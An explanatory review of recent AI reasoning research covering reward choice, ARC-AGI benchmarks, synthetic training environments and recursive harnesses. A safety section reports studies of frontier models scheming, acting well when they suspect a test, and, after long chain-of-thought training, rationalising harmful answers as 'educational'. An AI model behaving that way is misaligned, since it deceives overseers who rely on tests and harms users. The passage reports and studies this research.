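### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on mathematics usually differs from training for conversation in both the questions and how answers are rewarded. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts from contest mathematics, questions in several subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a known one, or from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response and is not given the correct answer.

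| Prompts and reward | MATH | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Several subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Several subjects, preference model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
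| Chat, preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to scores in mathematics and code. Training on chat, where no program checked the answers, raised the MATH score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although its prompts contained almost no programming.

Training on chat improved conversation more than training on mathematics did. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversation by using a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests. Training on mathematics with a checker raised the AlpacaEval score by 26 points, less than half the gain from training on chat with the preference model. The preference model added only four points on mathematics prompts, where responses differ little beyond the answer, but 13 on the more varied questions. Scores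 were lower throughout with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but chat training was still well ahead.

Training on chat probably brought out mathematical abilities that Qwen3-4B-Base already had, rather than teaching it much new mathematics. This fits the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the model's MATH score to 76.4%. The preference model may also have scored correct reasoning higher, even though it was not given the correct answer.

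The order of training mattered too. Training on mathematics with a checker, then on chat with the preference model, gave 83.2% on MATH, the best result for this base model, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry with Qwen3-8B-Base. But they limited training answers to 3,072 tokens and did not use the models' thinking mode, so the results may not hold for long chains of thought. On the hardest problems, from recent AIME exams, training on mathematics with a checker already gave slightly better results than chat training (14.3% compared with 11.7%).

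### Reasoning about safety rules

Safety training has to carry over to new situations, because developers can't foresee every harmful request. OpenAI taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and said in 2024 that this reasoning held up better in situations unlike the training data. On difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 71.4%. o1-preview also complied with more of the harmless requests that only look suspicious (97.6% compared with 92.4% on one benchmark), so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

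These results are good evidence that o1-preview was safer than GPT-4o on those prompts. They are weaker evidence of generalization, because OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how the test prompts differed from the training data, and because the two models differed in much more than their safety training.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research found behavior consistent with scheming in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They then tested deliberative alignment, in which a model learns explicit rules against scheming and reviews them before it acts.

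The size of the effect depended on the setting. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models* reports that the training cut misbehavior about thirtyfold in controlled tests, but only halved deception in scenarios meant to represent real ChatGPT use. The tests may not have measured the same behavior in both settings, so comparing the results gives only a rough idea of how much protection is lost outside the controlled tests.

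Good results in the controlled tests are also hard to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that models are increasingly able to recognize when their alignment is being tested.

Training on long chains of thought can also weaken safety when the training data contains no safety rules. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, two Qwen3 models and InternLM2.5-20B, on mathematics with long chains of thought, and all three became considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the same problems and final solutions without the chains of thought increased compliance much less. The base models often gave a short refusal, but after the long-chain training a model might begin with a warning, describe the request in its reasoning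 as "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details.

Such self-justification appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with long chains of thought, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. It became more common during training as the rate of harmful answers rose (a correlation of 0.98), though two quantities that both grow during training can correlate without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to persist when they met obstacles and had come to treat refusal as an obstacle too.

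The experiment included no safety training, so it doesn't show whether such training would have repaired the damage. R1's developers did include some, using a model they had trained on 106,000 labeled responses to reward R1 for harmlessness. They rated R1's safety without external filters as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

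## Tasks designed to be unfamiliar

The prompt gives the full rules for the Tower of Hanoi and the other puzzles that can be made larger. Other tests leave out the rules, so the solver has to infer them from a few examples or discover them by trial and error. The best known is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how good it is at any one task. For example, a program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games is very skilled but may still learn slowly.

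### Puzzles with an unstated rule

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, and one more grid without a partner. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to produce the missing grid exactly (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Suppose the first grid of each pair shows a gray box with a gap in one side and a colored dot in line with the gap. In the second grid, a line of the dot's color runs from the dot through the gap to the edge of the grid. If the last grid has a larger box, a gap on the left and a green dot, the answer is a green line running left. A solver that had only noticed red lines going up would get it wrong.

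The puzzles require only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count. They require no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help.

Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. Programs scored much lower. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models improved on other benchmarks as developers added training data, but they made little progress on this one until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, with the breakthrough coming from o3 in December 2024. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, conventional models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so model size and training data alone don't explain the improvement.

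ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several steps or rules in each puzzle, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. AI scores fell sharply. One small network that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2, and the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. A program from the company Poetiq, which had the model repeatedly revise its solutions, raised that to 54% at about $31 per puzzle. A year later, the competition's winning system scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

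### Practice on the format

Chollet and colleagues suspect that part of this improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. They published training puzzles so that solvers could learn the format, and using those is uncontroversial. But a developer can also have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practiced, so keeping the test puzzles secret does not guarantee that they are unfamiliar.

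Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colors as digits, and the prompt did not mention ARC or specify which color each digit represented. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in the standard ARC code. Its training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material, which is unsurprising because the first puzzles had been public since 2019. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't measure how much this material helped or tell whether it was included deliberately.

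A good score on these puzzles doesn't require broad reasoning ability. The network that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 has only 7 million parameters and can do nothing except ARC puzzles. Another ARC-only network, with 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, solved 20% by learning from each puzzle separately.

### Choosing what to try

The ARC puzzles present all the evidence at once. In many unfamiliar situations, the solver also has to decide what to try next. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested this ability in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, using the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover others, such as steam from fire and water. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything.

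| Player | Average number of elements found in 500 tries |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

o1 was the only reasoning model in this comparison. It repeated fewer pairs than the others and favored elements likely to lead to many more. "Human", for instance, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The conventional models mostly chose elements they had rarely used, with little regard for where those might lead.

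To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the internal activity of the larger Llama model, which processes its input in successive layers. Information about how rarely the model had used an element was clearest in layer 2, and the model's choice was easiest to predict from layer 1. Information about an element's prospects was clearest only in layer 72. They conclude that the model settles on a choice before it has processed those prospects. A chain of thought might help by letting a model compare prospects in writing first, but they did not examine o1's internal activity, so this remains a guess.

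The game is also a poor test of unfamiliar rules. Its combinations follow the everyday meanings of words, and players have published lists of them online, so o1 may have already known some of them. o1's low rate of repeated pairs is better evidence of good exploration, because it didn't need to know the combinations to avoid repeating itself.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests exploration with games made for the benchmark. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

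The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that resembled an existing game. They checked that two new games differed enough by asking whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

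The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by the median person who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and in a game with six levels the first is worth 1/21 of the total. The testers also stop a model after about five times the human number of actions. A model that finished only the first level of every six-level game would therefore score between about 0.2% and 4.8%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%, so they rarely got beyond the start. Newer models did no better in May, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

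The designers' claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten results for the game sp80. Two people finished all six levels, and three finished only one level. The human baseline for each level leaves out anyone who failed it, so a typical person would score well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

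### Remembering earlier moves

OpenAI mainly objected to the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on hidden games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

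The designers had chosen a plain harness because a more elaborate one can contain its programmers' own insights about the games. They hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested these on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This result is a good reason to distrust specialized harnesses, but it is a weaker objection to OpenAI's settings, which gave the model no information about the games and only let it keep its own thoughts. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

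ARC Prize now publishes scores for two setups. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while a "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The first row below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and the others come from Faisal's report on the December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
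|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Better memory explains only part of the progress since July. Sol also had its reasoning and condensed history when it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

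It still cost far more than a person. Its best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set used for such tests. The human testers earned $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They tried about nine games per session, so each game cost between $13 and $21.

### Writing the rules down

ARC Prize attributes much of Astra's success to how it recorded what it had learned. Astra turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the current position and planning moves.

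Several teams have built this practice into their harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against earlier play, and use it to plan. The 99% score is somewhat inflated because they ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, tried Claude Fable 5 on any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The score also covers only the public games.

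*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that provides stronger evidence because it ran offline in the official competition. The system used an open Qwen model that tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The model's parameters did not change in response to the test games, so it could learn about a new game only through its chain of thought and those files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours.

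The best early entries worked quite differently from the newer systems, which form a theory of the game and test it. The winner of a 2025 preview with three hidden games scored 12.58%. It used a small network to learn which actions changed the picture, then searched widely for a solution. The newer approach is much closer to what Chollet set out to measure.

### General ability or targeted training

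Models have reached high scores on each version of ARC-AGI faster than on the last. ARC-AGI-1 took about five years. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in one year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, or developers may have become quicker at training for each new test.

The second explanation is harder to defend for ARC-AGI-3, where the hidden games differ from the public ones by design. A developer could still have a model practice on thousands of invented games with unstated rules. The designers call this overfitting to the domain, because it could raise the score without improving the model at anything else. That seems too strict in one respect, because a model that has learned from practice games how to explore a game it has never seen has generalized, much as a human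 tester may benefit from years of playing video games. But the score can't show whether the skill extends beyond small games on a colored grid.

More secrecy would only partly resolve this. When ARC Prize tests a commercial model, the hidden games pass through the developer's servers, so there is a small risk of leaks. ARC Prize reserves another 55 games for its offline competition, where the winning system scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. Leaks are very unlikely there, but the competitors built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Running a general model on those 55 games would give better evidence, if there were proof that its developer had not trained it on anything similar.

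Results on other kinds of work are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees. A near-perfect ARC score therefore doesn't guarantee competence elsewhere, but these tasks differ from the games in many ways, so the result doesn't prove that skill at exploring games fails to transfer. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus was impressed that the model built explicit symbolic models of the games, but he considers it unknown how robust this ability is and expects it to work best where answers are easy to check.

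When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported Chollet's argument that any true artificial general intelligence would eventually solve it, since ordinary people can. But solving the test doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence, and the designers don't treat the near-perfect scores on it as settling the question. They are preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

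## Broader training and programs that split up tasks

If practice on thousands of invented games can prepare a model for new ones, thousands of invented reasoning tasks might prepare it for other unfamiliar problems. Writing that many tasks by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models to write them. A program around the model can also make a task less unfamiliar by splitting it into pieces like those the model already handles well.

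### Writing training environments automatically

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, an environment is a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. People designed the early collections by hand, including SynLogic, which has 35 kinds of task. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the environments instead.

They started from about 100 keywords, such as "topological sort" and "time scheduling", and asked Claude for eight tasks on each. For every task, Claude wrote code that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty, puts them into words and checks a proposed answer. One task is to find the path with the smallest total through a grid of numbers from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down. If the rows are 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, the best path goes down the left edge and along the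 bottom, and adds up to 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 24. Moving right from the 5 to the 1, instead of down to the 3, gives a total of at least 25, even though 1 is the smaller number. The checker computes the smallest total with a standard algorithm and compares it with the model's answer.

Claude then checked the code and questions for ambiguous wording and loopholes, and could revise a rejected environment once. Finally, it tried to solve problems at five levels of difficulty, and He and colleagues kept only the environments where its success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This removed tasks that were always easy or always impossible. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 remained.

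He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The training data partly depends on BIG-Bench Hard, because many of the keywords came from showing a language model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. The Extra Hard version tests the same skills, and a model that always gave the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt included three worked examples, so a few demonstrations can replace much of the training. The mathematics results are the best evidence of transfer, since the environments contained no school word problems or contest questions.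 But Qwen2.5 had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the training may mainly have made it more reliable.

### Number and variety

He and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the total number of problems at about 16,000.

| Environments | Problems from each | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |

The model did best with the most environments, but it did slightly worse with 100 than with 25, so a difference of a point or two may depend on which environments were sampled. A larger collection is also more likely to include something close to each of the 23 test tasks, so greater variety could have helped either by teaching a general skill or by covering more of the test.

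Leading developers have struck this balance differently. DeepSeek-V3.2's artificial environments had two or three tasks each, compared with about 38 in ReSyn. GLM-5's software-engineering environments were far more numerous but all of one broad kind. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pre-training. If so, such training can improve a model a great deal, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from variety.

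Researchers can also create new tasks by combining existing ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins compatible environments from a pool of 300 into composite problems. It trains two 14-billion-parameter models and tests them on six benchmarks not used in training, which cover programming, mathematics, logic, instruction following and long texts. The study is too generous in counting any improvement on them as genuine generalization, because a benchmark can be absent from the training data and still resemble it. *TRON* (2026) lists one of the six, Enigmata, among systems that generate puzzles with code.

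### A program that divides the task

The main harness changes for ARC-AGI-3 helped models remember earlier moves. A Recursive Language Model (RLM), a method Alex Zhang developed in Omar Khattab's group at MIT, also divides the task. Its harness stores a long input as a variable in a Python session, and the main model receives only a description of it, such as its length. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The answers go into other variables, so the main model doesn't have to read them all.

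Suppose the task is to count how many emails in an archive contain a link. The main model can split the archive into pieces, have each piece counted in a separate call, and add up the results. An archive 32 times as large needs more calls, but the program is nearly the same and each call is as short as before.

Zhang and Khattab made the general argument in a July 2026 post, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. According to *RLM Code*, an open-source project built on the same method, a harness should make each call "locally in-distribution", or similar to what the model knows, even when the whole task is not. The main model sees a task's structure but not its content, so two tasks from different fields that divide in the same way will look nearly identical to it. A strategy learned on one can then work on the other.

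According to Latent Space's *not much happened today* (2026), the post reports that models trained on short tasks succeeded on tasks 8 to 32 times longer. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) recounts that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced part of this result with Qwen3-4B. The training inputs were 32,000-token sets from TREC, a collection of questions to sort by type. The skill carried over to TREC inputs of 256,000 tokens and to a spam task with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

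In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) test whether Qwen3-4B can find eight target passages, called needles, hidden in a million tokens of text. In the harness, the model solved almost none of these problems at first, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning on texts of 32,000 tokens with one needle. The model therefore had to learn how to use the harness. A conventional model trained to find two needles fails at eight, according to Woods (2026), in *Solving AI’s ‘Last Mile’ Problem with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Omar Khattab*. Finding needles suits an RLM, though, because code can search a text of any length.

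Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, also saw gains when it used an RLM to review the documents behind company acquisitions. In the company's own tests, the harness raised the share of grading criteria met by an average of 39.1 percentage points across seven models. Reinforcement learning within the harness then raised a Qwen3.5 model's score from 29.9% to 63.0% on 50 sets of documents kept out of training, though the model had trained on the same task.

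A related method, *Reasoning Cache*, splits the chain of thought itself into repeated rounds of reasoning and summarizing. It reaches reasoning lengths about ten times those in training.

### Why seeing less can help

An RLM differs from a plain model in several ways, including its ability to run code. To isolate the effect of dividing the task, Yang, Li and colleagues (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026) trained small six-layer models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is reduced to its last digit, 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

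One model had the whole chain of thought in its context at every step, while the other, a recursive model, had only the current subproblem and the answers to any smaller subproblems it had called. Both were trained on the same solved expressions, with chains of up to 595 tokens.

| Length of chain, compared with the training limit | Whole chain visible | Only current subproblem visible |
|---|---|---|
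| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Beyond twice the training limit, the model that saw everything did about as well as guessing a digit. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model could in principle follow the recursive method with only a constant-factor increase in parameters. But it can also learn a shortcut, such as copying a number that happened to equal the answer in training from a part of the chain that the recursive model never sees.

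Their theory assumes that a learner picks the rule with the shortest description that fits its examples. On new problems from the same distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is then at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here L is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true rule, and n is the number of examples. If L is 1,000, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 7.0%. On familiar problems, letting the learner choose among a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits to L and raises the limit to 7.1%. The formula gives no guarantee out of distribution, and a learner with more rules to choose from can choose a shorter one that fails there.

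Once the recursive model has learned to solve a subproblem, it is guaranteed to solve it within any larger task. The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems, and accuracy fell on the longest chains, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

### When the division goes wrong

A model also has to find a suitable way to divide the task. LongCoT-mini has 500 problems, each made of linked subproblems that models can solve separately. Zhang and Khattab's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* compares GPT-5.2's published scores with its scores as an RLM.

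| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 as an RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

LongCoT attributes part of the gain in logic and chess to the RLM's ability to run solver programs. In mathematics and computer science, the RLM often tried every possibility until it ran out of time. When it passed subproblems to other calls, it rarely checked their answers.

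Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code read the attempts and write advice that explained how the problems were linked and included a worked example. With this advice the RLM solved 65.6%, whereas similar advice generally made GPT-5.2 alone perform worse. However, Claude had seen attempts at the same test problems, so the 65.6% does not measure performance on unseen problems. "The 'Mismanaged Geniuses' Hypothesis" acknowledges that dividing a task must itself be familiar to the model. Dividing the task was apparently unfamiliar in two of the five subjects.

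Dividing a task further can hurt performance. Wang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that one level of calls helped on complex tasks. Letting those calls make further calls lowered accuracy, as did using an RLM for simple searches. In one case, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that a harness prescribing only the first few steps can succeed more often than one prescribing the whole procedure.

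Mistakes also add up across calls, as they do across moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The harness can keep accuracy per call from falling as the task grows, but a very long task still needs a way to catch errors.

### Wide coverage or general skill

Critics regard wide coverage as brute force, because each new environment may only make one more kind of problem familiar. Zhao and colleagues called fine-tuning a patch for this reason. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model relying mainly on pattern matching can't reliably go beyond swapping fragments that give identical results. For instance, if its training shows that 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 have the same effect, it can swap them, but this doesn't help with a fragment whose effect it has never observed. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) argues the opposite, that larger models and more data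 can produce a general ability to combine familiar parts.

The shortest-rule theory suggests how varied training data could produce a general skill. Suppose a model has to accept strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two strings fits the data but fails on 000111. Adding longer examples would lengthen the list but not the general rule, so the rule would eventually be shorter. Repeating the short examples would not have this effect. By this reasoning, training data has to include problems on which shortcuts fail, and thousands of similar environments may not provide them.

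A good test would increase the number of environments while holding the number of problems fixed, then measure accuracy on whole families of tasks that had no influence on the training set. It would also rank those families by their similarity to the nearest training environment. If training only adds coverage, only the most similar families should improve. If it builds a general skill, distant families should improve too, and the model should learn new ones from fewer examples. ReSyn's comparison held the number of problems fixed, but some of its keywords came from its main test. Models now master ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which are better separated from the public ones, but the hidden games all belong to one narrow family.

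Another informative test uses tasks that look alike but need different methods. Hurley built one by asking how many different people had sent the emails in an archive. Suppose Alice and Bob sent the emails in the first piece of the archive, and Alice, Bob and Carol sent those in the second. Adding the counts gives five, but there were only three senders. A model that had only learned to split and add would make this mistake.

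Hurley compared Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with a version trained for use as an RLM. On 13 matched pairs of tasks, the two versions double-counted equally often, twice each in one run and once each in another. But relative to accuracy on ordinary counting, the trained version's accuracy on the sender task was 8 points worse than the original's in the first run and 46 points worse in the second, though only the random seed differed. Hurley also did not measure whether the two tasks looked alike to the main model, so the experiment does not show whether training in a harness can make a model carry over the wrong strategy.
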